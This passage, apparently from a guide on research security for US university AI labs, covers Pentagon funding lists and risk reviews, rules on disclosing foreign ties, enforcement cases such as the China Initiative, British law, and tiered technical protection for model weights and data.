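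- the Commerce Department's Entity List, Military End-User List and Denied Persons List;
- the State Department's list of parties barred from the arms trade;
- two lists, set out in defence acts, of Chinese telecommunications and semiconductor companies;
- the Federal Communications Commission's list of risky communications equipment;
- the Department of Homeland Security's list under the Uyghur forced-labour law; and
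- the annex to a 2021 presidential order on investment in Chinese military companies.

A match means something different on each list. A company on the forced-labour list may have no connection with weapons or secret research, but its employees still count as listed co-authors.

The Pentagon shortened the look-back period from ten years to five. Hogan Lovells notes that older ties may still be part of the overall assessment, although they are less likely to lead to conditions. But reviewers use the lists in force at the time of the review. A professor who wrote a paper with researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2023 could not have known that the Pentagon would add the university to the Section 1286 list three years later, but the paper now counts against the professor's next proposal.

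An "affiliation" includes postdoctoral, visiting, honorary and unpaid posts, but not being a student. A doctorate that a professor earned at Beihang four years ago is therefore not an affiliation to explain, but a month there as an unpaid visiting professor is.

The matrix also bars projects that use equipment from an organisation on any of the lists. Northwestern reports that this applies only to future awards, and to the funded project rather than the whole university. The rule could still affect many AI labs, because the Section 1260H list now has 188 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. A lab cannot use a Unitree robot in a new Pentagon project. Whether it can use one of Alibaba's free Qwen models is less clear, because the matrix does not define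 equipment. A downloaded file is not equipment in the ordinary sense, but the lab should get a written answer before building a project on a Qwen model.

None of the four factors concerns the subject of the research, so a professor who surveys antelope populations and one who plans routes for drone swarms get the same result if they have the same ties. This makes the matrix easier to apply consistently, but funding offices have to adjust the conditions themselves to reflect how much an adversary would gain from the work.

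### The Section 1286 list and the funding ban

The Section 1286 list is named after a section of the 2019 defence act. It matters most to universities because it mainly names academic and research institutions. The edition published in July 2026 is titled the fiscal year 2025 list. The Department of War said it had confirmed risky activities at all 130 institutions on it, but did not publish the evidence for each one.

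Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* reported that 88 of the 130 listed institutions are in mainland China. The University of Illinois counted more than 25 additions, including Shanghai Jiao Tong and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fudan University is also new. These are among China's largest research institutions, so many American AI professors who had no co-authors at listed institutions in June had some in August.

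Section 215 of the 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon from spending that year's money on university awards made "for the specific purposes of" fundamental research in collaboration with a listed institution or its employees. The Pentagon takes this to mean research that the proposal itself describes as joint work. An assistant secretary can waive the ban for a single award if that serves national security. The ban first appeared as section 238 of the previous year's act, according to AAU's *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024). McKenzie (2025) reported in *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* that section 215 extended it for one year.

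The ban in the matrix is wider, because it covers all thirteen lists and also covers equipment. It is Pentagon policy and is not tied to one year's funding, so it does not depend on Congress renewing section 215. A Senate bill for the 2027 defence act would extend section 215 again, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. The Senate had not begun debate when the House passed its own bill on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

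Suppose a professor has a Pentagon grant for one project and works with a colleague at Fudan on another that uses no Pentagon money. The second project does not breach section 215. But any paper from it will require mitigation on the professor's next Pentagon proposal, and the Pentagon warns that collaborating with anyone at a listed institution may harm a researcher's eligibility for federal funds. A cautious university may end the second project even though the law allows it.

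Researchers have some protection against mistakes. According to AAU, the Pentagon must by law notify a person it suspects of knowingly working with a listed institution, and there must be a way to appeal.

### Why a joint paper is not enough for refusal

The Pentagon states in the matrix that co-authorship alone is not enough reason to deny funding. Its stated reason is that international collaboration helps fundamental research progress.

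Joint authorship is also weak evidence of risk. A large AI paper can have dozens of authors, and Hogan Lovells points out that some contribute very little. Readers cannot tell from a shared byline, or from the House committee's count of 1,400 papers, whether a co-author saw anything unpublished.

The protection is limited, because one listed co-author is still enough to require mitigation. Mitigation conditions take time to agree on, so a funding office with two equally good proposals might prefer the one that needs none. A young professor could sensibly avoid all Chinese co-authors, although the Pentagon has not asked for that.

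### An AI professor in the matrix

Suppose an American AI professor applies to the Pentagon in November 2026 for money to improve object tracking from moving cameras. The proposal has no foreign partner. In the past two years the professor has published two papers with a colleague at Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the professor also held a paid visiting post there that ended six years ago.

| Factor | What the university finds | Result |
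|---|---|---|
| Talent programmes | The professor has never joined one, and there is no sign that the co-author is in one | No mitigation needed |
| Funding | The pay for the visiting post stopped six years ago, and no other money came from a country of concern | No mitigation needed |
| Patents | None filed abroad or shared with the co-author | No mitigation needed |
| Listed organisations | The project has no listed partner and the post is too old to count, but the two papers are recent | Mitigation required |

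The Pentagon can fund the project with conditions. Under the previous ten-year look-back, the visiting post would have counted too.

The university has to check two of these results carefully. Senior Chinese academics often hold titles from state talent schemes, and the Pentagon lists several of these schemes, including the Changjiang Scholar professorship, as threats to national security. If the co-author's web page mentions a listed scheme, the first factor will probably require mitigation as well. The papers may also thank a Chinese agency that funded only the co-author, and a reviewer may not know that the professor received none of the money. Northwestern advises researchers to state in each paper which grant supported which author.

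Each funding office decides what mitigation a project needs, and the matrix does not prescribe a plan. Under a sensible plan for this professor, the lab would first close any account the co-author has on its cluster or code repository and confirm that nobody at Shanghai Jiao Tong will work on the project or receive its unpublished results. The professor would tell the university before travelling to a country of concern or starting new work with a listed institution. If the two colleagues have a third paper in progress, they could finish it, as long as it uses no project money or data and the professor tells the funding office.

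The plan should not require the professor to stop speaking to the colleague or to avoid Chinese students, because neither would protect anything the access rules don't already protect. Someone also needs to check that each condition is met. The Pentagon plans to inspect every award with mitigation measures once a year, along with at least a quarter of the others, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026).

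### The January 2026 memorandum and automated vetting

These yearly checks come from a memorandum that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, issued in January 2026. It barred research awards to companies on the Section 1260H list and, as AIP reported, to organisations with a documented history of stealing intellectual property. It also ordered a shared database of risk reviews so that Pentagon offices can see each other's findings. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* adds that officials will develop automated vetting and continuous monitoring "where practicable".

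The main argument for automation is the workload. Military Times reported that the Pentagon's inspector general found two people overseeing more than 27,000 academic research awards. When the newspaper asked about hiring more staff, a Pentagon official pointed to the plan for automated tools. Software can compare thousands of disclosure forms with thirteen lists overnight and repeat the search whenever a list changes. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense* expects the database and the monitoring to reveal suspicious foreign influence sooner. The Cipher Brief's *America's Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage* compares AI screening to an airport scheme that clears low-risk travellers quickly, and proposes that people review the cases the software flags.

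Critics agree that software can match names but doubt that it can interpret the matches. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Military Times that systems trained on publication records could repeat the mistakes of the China Initiative. Under that programme, the first Trump administration prosecuted dozens of scientists and later dropped most of the charges. About 30 percent of its 77 cases concerned academics accused of not disclosing Chinese partners or money, but often the rules had not required disclosure, or the partner or money did not exist. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who wants tighter safeguards, also thinks the Pentagon needs more people who know the language and the rules.

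The number of reviewers matters, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the 27,000 awards involve 81,000 researchers, 80 of whom are hiding a serious tie, and the software finds all 80 but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It would flag about 1,700 people, only about one in 21 of them correctly. Two reviewers would have some 850 cases each. They would be under pressure either to accept the software's results, which would in practice replace their own judgement, or to clear people without looking closely.

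The inspector general found that about 80 percent of the Air Force awards it sampled lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships. Software cannot check missing documents, so the Pentagon would probably gain more at first from completing its files than from software.

The Pentagon says it does not disclose how it weighs threats, regardless of whether people or machines assess them. It has some reason for this, since a foreign agency could use the criteria to avoid detection. But researchers who cannot learn why the system flagged them will struggle to correct a mistaken match, such as one with the wrong university in Xi'an. The Pentagon could show each flagged researcher the record that caused the flag without disclosing how it weighs threats.

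### How NSF, Canada and Britain judge the same ties

The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced its own review, TRUST (Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency), in June 2024. NSF considers researchers' current appointments and funding, whether they have disclosed what they should, and whether the work has foreseeable national security uses. It planned to begin with quantum research and later add other key technologies, including AI. Because the review covers the subject of the research, NSF can treat a study of antelopes differently from a study of drone swarms. But it also has to predict how research could be used, which is difficult in a dual-use field such as AI.

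Canada's 2024 rule blocks federal grants for work that aims to advance a listed sensitive technology if any researcher on the grant is affiliated with, or receives support from, a listed foreign institution. When they apply, researchers declare that they have no such tie. A computer scientist who builds a better vision model, for example, is advancing AI, but an ecologist who uses an existing one to count animals is not. The rule is easier to predict than the Pentagon's mitigation because applicants can read both lists beforehand, but it leaves less room for judgement, since a minor honorary post can block a whole grant.

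In Britain, a university can describe a proposed partnership to the Research Collaboration Advice Team, whose advisers draw on what different parts of government know about the partner and the technology. This helps with hidden funders and unclear ownership, which a list search can miss. But the team can help only when a university asks or the government already has a concern.

The British government can block some deals under a separate law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021. In July 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. The university had intended to go ahead, so advice alone might not have prevented the transfer.

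The professor in the worked example would be treated differently under each system. Canada would disregard the two joint papers because they are not a current affiliation. NSF would probably focus on whether the professor had disclosed everything and on the military uses of tracking. A British university might see no reason to contact the advice team, because the project has no foreign partner. Of these systems, only the Pentagon's treats the papers themselves as a reason to impose conditions.

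### The May 2026 proposal for all federal grants

In May 2026 the White House budget office, which sets common rules for federal grants, proposed barring federal funds for work with countries of concern. Funding would then depend on a partner institution's country rather than on a judgement about the institution itself. A university could apply such a rule quickly, and a risky institute could not avoid it by changing its name.

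The case against a ban by country is that most institutions in the countries it would cover are not on any list. A ban would end a joint study of bird migration along with a joint study of drone swarms, even though ending the bird study would protect nothing secret. It could also stop American researchers from learning what Chinese AI labs are doing.

Congress had recently declined to go so far. The SAFE Research Act would have barred federal grants to researchers with broadly defined ties to "hostile foreign entities". McKenzie reported that the American Physical Society and university groups opposed it, arguing that it would hinder American research. Congress left the bill out of the 2026 defence act and also dropped a plan to bar lead researchers on defence projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years. The same objections apply more strongly to a rule that covers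 whole countries and every agency.

A proposed grant rule does not bind universities until the budget office makes it final. An officer should check whether the rule is final and when it takes effect before ending a partnership because of it.

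## Disclosing foreign ties and money

The checks on partners and visitors depend heavily on what researchers report about themselves, because nobody can check a position against a list without knowing the position exists. US law requires researchers to disclose their foreign ties to the agencies that fund them, and separately requires universities to report large foreign gifts and contracts to the Department of Education.

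### What a researcher reports, and when

Researchers list foreign ties alongside domestic ones in the standard parts of a grant application, as Georgia Tech's *Federal Disclosures* explains. There is no special form for foreign ties. The table follows the NSF rules in Rutgers University's *Pre-award and Post-award Disclosure Resource Guide* (2026).

| What the researcher has | Where it goes |
|---|---|
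| An academic, professional or institutional post, paid or unpaid | Biographical sketch |
| Grants and other resources that support the researcher's work, even if they have no cash value | Current and pending support |
| Donated equipment or computing time worth $5,000 or more, for the proposed project | Facilities, equipment and other resources |
| The same kind of help for other work, if it takes up the researcher's time | Current and pending support |

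Researchers must disclose visiting and honorary posts if they relate to research. Free computing time is easy to overlook in an AI lab because a professor may think of it as a discount rather than as support.

Researchers submit this information with the proposal and report changes in their yearly project reports. If a university discovers that someone on an active NSF award left out a source of support, it has 30 days to tell NSF. Most universities also make staff declare outside work to their own department each year, and somebody has to compare those declarations with the grant forms.

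Researchers must also certify that they are not in a malign foreign talent recruitment program. Under the U.S. Code, anyone the agency counts as a covered individual must certify this with the proposal and every year of the award. The university must certify that it told them about the rule and that they complied. According to Boston University, NSF has collected the yearly certification since June 2025 from lead researchers on awards made on or after 20 May 2024. NIH followed on 25 January 2026, according to the University of Oregon. A false certification can lead to criminal prosecution and civil penalties.

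Funding agencies can ask for the contracts behind a researcher's disclosure. If a contract interferes with the funded work or duplicates it, the agency can remove the researcher or reduce or end the award. The agency has to show that its allegations are more likely true than not and, where feasible, let the researcher reply and appeal.

### When a talent programme is malign

The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, has two parts. Under part A, a foreign government or organisation gives the researcher something of value, which can be cash, research funding, travel or just an honorific title. In exchange, the researcher does or accepts at least one of the following:

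1. transfers intellectual property, data or other non-public information without authorisation;
2. has to recruit other people to the programme;
3. takes a post or sets up a laboratory or company abroad, in breach of the terms of a US grant;
4. cannot end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances;
5. has to do work that substantially overlaps with a US grant, or has less capacity to carry out that grant;
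6. has to win money from the foreign government's funding agencies for the foreign organisation;
7. has to leave out the US university or agency when acknowledging support, contrary to its rules;
8. has to hide the arrangement from the US employer or agency;
9. has a conflict of interest or commitment that breaches the terms of a US grant.

Part B is met if the sponsor is a country of concern or an organisation based in one, or if the institution or programme is on one of the Pentagon's Section 1286 lists. An arrangement must meet both parts, according to the University of Tennessee's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program*. The drafting is clumsy, and in 2024 the U.S. House of Representatives passed *HR 7686*, which would have removed part B and added "of concern" to part A.

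Suppose Fudan University makes an American AI professor an honorary professor. The professor gives one public lecture a year and can resign at any time. Part B applies because Fudan is in China, and the title is something of value. But the professor has accepted none of the nine terms, so the arrangement is not malign. The professor must still disclose it, and the Pentagon may attach conditions to a grant because of it. If Fudan also required the professor to leave the American university off papers, against that university's rules, the arrangement would become malign even without pay.

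A paid summer post is harder to judge. Suppose a university in Shenzhen pays the professor $30,000 to spend July teaching and working on image recognition. The pay alone doesn't make the post malign, so the officer needs to know whether the American university approved the absence, whether the work overlaps with a federal project and whether the professor can quit the post. If the answers are satisfactory, the professor can take the post and disclose it. If the Shenzhen work repeats what NSF is already paying for, the fifth term probably applies. The same overlap with a summer post in Zurich could break the grant's rules, but it would not normally be malign because Switzerland is not a country of concern.

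Suppose the Shenzhen contract forbids the professor to tell the American university about the post. The contract then meets the eighth term, however harmless the research is. The professor has to get the secrecy clause removed or leave the post before certifying, because disclosing the contract would not remove the clause. An ordinary promise to protect a company's technical secrets does not meet the term, provided that the professor may disclose the relationship itself.

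The law also prohibits agency policies that stop researchers from publishing uncontrolled work, attending international conferences or advising foreign students, unless a listed institution or programme funds, organises or manages the activity.

### What the university reports under section 117

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education*, requires a university to report gifts and contracts it receives from one foreign source if they total $250,000 or more in a calendar year. The report is due on 31 January or 31 July, whichever comes first. For a private source, the university normally gives only the total for each country. It must add the date, amount and conditions if the money comes with certain restrictions, such as on hiring faculty or setting up a research centre.

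Section 117 reports are a poor way to find a hidden funder. The $400,000 that the Singapore company offered for a better wildlife tracker is over the reporting threshold, but the university would ordinarily attribute the money to Singapore, where the company is incorporated, even though its majority owner is a holding company in Shenzhen. A payment to the professor personally would not appear in the report.

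It is better at showing the overall scale of foreign funding. Universities reported more than $5.2 billion for 2025, in over 8,300 transactions, according to Newsmax's *Colleges' Foreign Funding Raises Security Questions* (2026). Qatar accounted for over $1.1 billion and China for over $528 million. But the public dashboard does not show what the money was for, according to Mountain Media News' *Education Department data shows foreign contracts, gifts to US colleges topped $5B*. A large total may have little to do with research. The largest restricted government contract on record in late 2024 was $284 million from Kuwait for its students' tuition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 117 of the Higher Education Act* (2025).

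The Education Department wants to publish private funders' names as well. It released 92 in July 2026 and planned to release the rest, but the Association of American Universities sued. Quinn (2026) reports in *The Legal Battle to Reveal Universities' Foreign Funders* that a federal judge, Tanya Chutkan, temporarily blocked further publication in November and found that the law does not require universities to report private funders' identities. The case continues. Universities still have to file, and the next deadline is 31 January 2027.

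The government can sue a university that does not report and, if the failure was knowing or wilful, recover the cost of making it comply. The Education Department also treats reporting as a condition of federal student aid, but the Congressional Research Service found in 2025 that the department had never cut off a university's aid over section 117. The department opened 19 investigations between 2019 and 2021 and had resolved ten by January 2025. In September 2026 it opened investigations into Duke and the University of North Dakota. According to the National Law Review, investigators asked for records of research collaborations and talent programmes, which go well beyond what a section 117 report contains.

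### The allegations about Harvard Global

The House Education and Workforce Committee's *Compromised Independence* concerns Harvard Global, a nonprofit that Harvard set up in 2012 to support its work abroad. In August 2026 two House committees alleged that the nonprofit "appears to be designed to circumvent" the reporting rules.

The committees' main evidence is a passage from Harvard Global's website. According to the passage, if Harvard could not accept a sponsor's terms for legal or financial reasons, Harvard Global might accept the award instead, and Harvard researchers would then do the work with Harvard's resources. They say that Harvard Global deleted the passage after the committees sent Harvard's lawyers a draft. They also cite tax records showing that Harvard Global's revenue rose from about $621,000 in tax year 2012 to more than $7 million in 2023.

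These facts show that foreign money could pass through Harvard Global, but not that Harvard failed to report it. In their account of Harvard Global, the committees identify no gift or contract missing from Harvard's reports. Harvard University's *Harvard Global* lists the organisation's usual international sponsors as European Union programmes and bodies funded by British aid, and says that others need approval from university leaders. Lyons-Weiler (2026), a blogger who supports further investigation, notes that Harvard Global says it records its awards in Harvard's grants system. Harvard has rejected what it called "mischaracterizations" in the House report, but its statement, as quoted in Salinas's *Ivy League Elite Quietly Collaborated With China's Top Defense Universities*, does not specifically address Harvard Global.

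Under 2023 Education Department guidance, a university may have to report foreign money even if it arrives through an intermediary. Investigators could check whether Harvard reported such money by comparing each large foreign award to Harvard Global with Harvard's reports. The department has been conducting a wider review of Harvard's reporting since April 2025. The House has also passed the DETERRENT Act, but the Senate has not. The bill would write the rule on intermediaries into law and lower the reporting threshold to $50,000, or to zero for countries of concern.

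### Ohio State and other settlements

On 31 August 2026, Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million over ties that it had allegedly failed to disclose to NASA and NSF. According to the government's account in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the Ohio State professor C.K. Shum held posts at Chinese universities and state research organisations. Shum had reported these posts to his department every year since at least 2014, but the university did not pass the information on.

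The government also contends that Ohio State learned in September 2019 that Shum was in China's Thousand Talents programme, but did not tell the agencies until 2023. Federal law separately restricts the use of NASA money for work with China. Ohio State denies the allegations. It told Higher Ed Dive that it had reported the ties itself and cooperated with the investigation. It dismissed Shum in January 2026. The agreement leaves the government free to bring a claim under the False Claims Act.

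If the government's account is right, the failure was mostly administrative. The university already had the yearly forms, and an officer who compared them with the grant applications could have found the missing posts years earlier. This was Ohio State's second such settlement. In 2022 it paid $875,689 over another professor's foreign support, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ohio State University Pays Over $875,000 to Resolve Allegations*. Stanford paid $1.9 million in 2023 over similar allegations, also without a finding of liability, according to UPI (2023).

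### The National Institutes of Health inquiries

NIH began writing to universities in 2018 about scientists it suspected of hiding foreign ties. The journal Science reported that by early 2023 NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists, 103 of whom had lost their jobs. In just 14 cases, universities found nothing to support the suspicion. About 81 percent of the scientists identified as Asian, and 91 percent of the collaborations in question were with China.

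The agency's earlier figures, from June 2020, show more clearly what these scientists had done. Of 189 scientists, 133 had not disclosed a foreign grant and about half had not disclosed a talent programme. Only about 5 percent of the cases involved a breach of peer review, such as passing on a confidential grant application. The 103 lost jobs do not mean 103 proven cases of serious misconduct, because many of the scientists resigned and universities made their decisions knowing that NIH could withhold money.

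### The China Initiative

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022. The initiative was meant to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but many of its cases against academics were about grant forms.

The two most detailed counts, both from December 2021, give different shares for academic cases. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants and classed 23 of the cases as "research integrity", which is the 30 percent mentioned earlier. Bloomberg News examined 50 indictments and put 38 percent of them, or about 19, in a similar category. The numbers of academic cases are close, and the shares differ mainly because Bloomberg used the cases then on the department's web page, while MIT Technology Review also used court records and older versions of the page. The department never defined what made a case part of the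 initiative, and it removed 17 cases from the page after MIT Technology Review asked about them.

Accounts that mention dozens of scientists probably use a broader definition. In 2020, prosecutors charged several visiting Chinese researchers with hiding military ties on visa applications, then dropped five of those cases in July 2021. A count of undisclosed funding would leave out those researchers, as well as Ji Chaoqun, a former graduate student in Chicago whom a jury convicted in 2022 of acting as an agent of Chinese intelligence.

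Prosecutors usually charged the academics with making false statements or with wire fraud, on the theory that they had obtained grants by hiding their foreign ties. Some also faced tax charges. Bloomberg found that none of the academics in its disclosure group was accused of spying and that prosecutors had already dropped almost half of those cases. The outcomes of the better-known cases varied widely.

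| Academic | Main accusation | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Song Guo Zheng, Ohio State | Hid Chinese funding from NIH | Pleaded guilty; 37 months in prison |
| Simon Ang, Arkansas | Lied to the FBI about patents in China | Pleaded guilty; a year and a day in prison |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Lied about a talent programme and hid income | Jury convicted; six months of home confinement and a fine |
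| Anming Hu, Tennessee | Hid a Chinese post from NASA | Jury could not agree; judge acquitted |
| Gang Chen, MIT | Hid Chinese ties from the Department of Energy | Prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Franklin Tao, Kansas | Hid a Chinese post | Jury convicted on four counts; judges overturned all four |

The date of a tally therefore matters too. Chen's case ended in January 2022, after both tallies, and an appeals court overturned Tao's last conviction only in July 2024. When the department closed the initiative, it said it had found no racial bias in the prosecutions but that grouping them under one name had given a harmful impression of the department.

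### Whether disclosure is the fairest tool

The argument for disclosure, which JASON made in 2019, is that every researcher answers the same questions and remains free to work with foreign colleagues. Researchers who answer honestly have little to fear from a later discovery, and the university can act on a lie without having to guess at anyone's loyalties. Some of the cases support this argument, since a funder or employer had good reason to know about Zheng's funding and Ang's patents.

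Critics reply that disclosure rules catch mistakes on forms more often than theft. Someone who plans to copy a lab's model weights can fill in every form correctly. The NIH figures are consistent with this, since failures to disclose greatly outnumbered breaches of confidentiality. However, NIH was looking for undisclosed ties, so its figures cannot show how common theft was. An undisclosed foreign grant can also be more than a trivial error, because two funders may be paying for the same work.

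Disclosure is probably the fairest available tool for finding conflicts of interest, but it does little to prevent theft. It is fair only if the rules are clear and agencies enforce them evenly. The judge in Hu's case found too little evidence that Hu had meant to deceive NASA, whose guidance on working with China was confusing. The common forms have since made such confusion less likely. Although the forms apply equally to everyone, they do not affect whom the government chooses to investigate, so they do little to reassure a Chinese-born professor who expects closer scrutiny of any mistake.

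### British offences and the register

The United Kingdom relies less on grant forms and more on criminal law. Kingsley Napley's *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026) describes two offences in the National Security Act 2023 that matter to a lab with a hidden funder. Section 3, which carries up to 14 years in prison, covers conduct likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service in its UK-related activities. Section 17 covers taking a material benefit, such as research funding, from such a service.

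A researcher can commit either offence without knowing the truth, if they ought reasonably to have known it. The court considers what else the person knew. Before September 2026, a computer scientist who had never heard of the China General Technology Research Institute could reasonably have missed its link to Chinese intelligence. The law firm argues that universities and their staff can no longer plead ignorance after MI5's public alert, though that may be too strong for a researcher who knows only the Chinese university that passed the money on. A professor who has read the alert and sees the institute's name in a contract would struggle to use that defence. Section 17 also covers keeping a benefit, so a lab that already has the money needs legal advice before spending it.

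The university can be guilty too. According to Kingsley Napley, its senior leaders can be personally liable if the offence resulted from their consent, connivance or neglect.

The same act created the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which opened in July 2025. Anyone directed by a foreign state to carry out political influence activities in the UK, such as lobbying ministers, must register the arrangement within 28 days. A stricter tier requires people to register before they begin almost any activity in the UK at the direction of a listed state. At launch, this tier covered Russia and Iran, but not China.

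Funding alone does not count as direction. A British lab that received an ordinary grant for image recognition from a Chinese ministry would not have to register under the political tier. It would have to register if the ministry also told the lab's professor to lobby the government against export controls on chips. The register therefore would not have revealed the Chinese institute's research funding.

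## Protecting models, data and computers on an open campus

Requiring researchers to disclose foreign ties does not prevent them from copying files, so a lab also needs technical protection for anything it does not intend to release. This is harder on a campus than in most companies because many groups share the same computers and some of their members log in from other countries. A lab can keep the work manageable by sorting its projects into tiers and spending most of its effort on the few that need strong protection.

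### Sorting projects into tiers

Four tiers are enough for most AI labs.

| Tier | Typical contents | Storage | Access | Logging | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Public data, and code and weights meant for release | Shared cluster, public repositories | Anyone may read; lab members may make changes | Changes to released files | Shared cluster |
| Internal | Unpublished results, code for the next paper | Private project folder on the cluster | Members of the project | Logins and large downloads | Shared cluster |
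| Restricted | Patient records, a sponsor's confidential data, weights trained on either | Encrypted university servers, no copies on laptops | Named people, with a review every term | Every time someone opens or copies a file | Reserved machines with a limited outbound connection |
| Controlled | Controlled unclassified information, export-controlled data | A separate enclave that meets government rules | People whom the agency and export law allow | Whatever the rules require, with regular review | Machines inside the enclave |

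The law or a contract sets a project's minimum tier, and the lab can choose a higher one if its own scoring suggests a serious loss. Of the three projects scored earlier, the open language model belongs in the open tier and the hospital model in the restricted tier. The drone vision system is restricted if the sponsor's footage is only confidential, and controlled if the footage falls under government rules.

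One project can have files in several tiers. The drone lab can develop its code in an ordinary project folder and keep only the footage and the weights trained on it in the enclave. Weights should start in the same tier as their training data, because they can reveal parts of it.

A tier should also have an end date. RAND pointed out in its 2024 report on model weights that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. To guard the released version against tampering, the lab can publish a checksum on a separate website. A checksum is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the weights.

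### Why the strictest tier cannot be the default

Putting everything in the controlled tier would hamper most AI research, which needs the people and network connections that the tier keeps out. A student would need a review to bring in a public dataset or send a graph to a co-author. The enclave would need about as many processors as the shared cluster, and security staff would have to read the logs of hundreds of harmless projects to find the one that mattered.

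Researchers with a deadline will also look for somewhere easier to work. If a strict rule keeps patient records on a secure server that is too slow, and a student copies them to a laptop as a result, the rule has made the records less safe.

Know-how is the hardest to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied RAND's approach to the techniques behind AI models, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It found that strong protection against states could require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A university that adopted these measures for ordinary AI research would give up much of its teaching and collaboration to protect methods it plans to publish.

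### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. At 1 gigabit a second, a common speed for an office connection, copying the model takes about 19 minutes. At 100 gigabits a second, which some research universities provide for moving large datasets, it takes about 11 seconds. Slow disks and other traffic would lengthen these times somewhat.

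The table compares this model with the small wildlife tracker and with 2 terabytes of drone footage. The last column shows what happens if the lab allows only 5 gigabytes a day to leave the machines.

| What someone copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 gigabits a second | With a limit of 5 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife tracker | 0.1 gigabytes | Under 1 second | Almost at once | Well within one day's limit |
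| Model with 70 billion weights | 140 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 11 seconds | 28 days |
| Drone footage | 2,000 gigabytes | 4.4 hours | Under 3 minutes | 400 days |

If someone copies the large model on Friday night, reading the log on Monday can help staff identify who did it, but they cannot undo the copying. Even an automatic alert is little use if staff have only 11 seconds to respond. The outbound limit gives them those 28 days to notice, if somebody checks the logs during that time. The logs should record how much data leaves, and the lab should keep them on a separate machine where project members cannot edit them.

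The limit does nothing for the tracker. To make copying it take a month, the lab would have to allow only about 3 megabytes a day, which could block a single detailed picture. For small models the lab has to rely on controlling who can open the file. A network limit also has no effect on memory sticks, so restricted machines need locked rooms and disabled ports.

Experts consulted by RAND disagreed about outbound limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, makes a limit built into the hardware a central protection, but states that it works only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need to take out. A frontier language model meets this condition, but a university's specialised model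 often does not.

### Clusters that many people share

In May 2020, intruders used stolen login details to break into academic supercomputers in several European countries. ARCHER, then the UK's national research supercomputer, was offline for more than a week, and its users had to replace their passwords and login keys. A European academic security team reported that one group was using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Intruders can stop the work of every group on a shared system even if they have no interest in the research.

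On a shared cluster, one stolen account puts an intruder on the same machines as everyone else. A more ordinary problem is a folder that everyone with an account can read. A student may share it with everyone for a day to help a colleague and forget to restrict it again, and months later the lab may put a sponsor's data in it.

Most of the remedies take little effort. The cluster's managers can make new folders private by default and give every user a personal account that expires when the person's post or visit ends. They can require a second proof of identity at login and send all large transfers through one gateway that records them. Once a term, they can send each lab a list of its open folders and unused accounts. The lab's professor, who knows which visitors have left, can probably check the list in less than an hour.

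The same rules should apply to a co-author in Beijing and one in Boston, although the lab must separately check whether remote use counts as an export. Each should see only the folders for the project they share with the lab. Private folders are not enough for restricted work, because other people's programs run on the shared machines and the cluster's administrators can usually read everything. The lab should reserve machines for restricted work and clear the machines' temporary storage after each job.

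### Rules for controlled unclassified information

A lab has much less choice when it holds controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is not secret but still needs protection. It can include technical data from a defence sponsor and results the lab produces for the government. According to COGR, the lab may not share it with anyone else, even a collaborator or subcontractor, without written authorisation from the agency that controls it.

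NIST SP 800-171 is the standard for protecting controlled unclassified information outside government. It contains 110 requirements in 14 groups, including access control, staff training, incident response and physical protection. For Pentagon contracts, the duty to meet it usually comes from clause 252.204-7012, so the contracts office should look for that number before anyone signs. The standard can also matter to labs without defence funding. COGR notes that a Justice Department programme on sensitive personal data and a National Institutes of Health policy on human tissue samples both use it as a benchmark.

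For years, defence contractors mostly assessed themselves. The Pentagon's certification scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), adds outside checks at three levels:

- Level 1 has 15 basic requirements for contract information that is not meant for the public.
- Level 2 applies the 110 requirements to controlled unclassified information.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most sensitive unclassified work.

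Under the schedule the Pentagon set in 2025, contracts could require self-assessments from November 2025 and outside certification at Level 2 from 10 November 2026. A university cannot win a contract unless it has the level that contract requires.

Much university research falls outside the scheme because it is fundamental research. COGR looks for a contract that leaves the university free to publish and contains no controlled unclassified information or restrictive security clauses. If the contract's wording is unclear, the university should get the agency to clarify it in writing.

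### What a compliant enclave costs

Most universities could not bring a whole campus up to this standard, so they build an enclave, a separate set of computers, storage and accounts. The assessors then examine the enclave and the services it depends on instead of every laptop in the computer science department.

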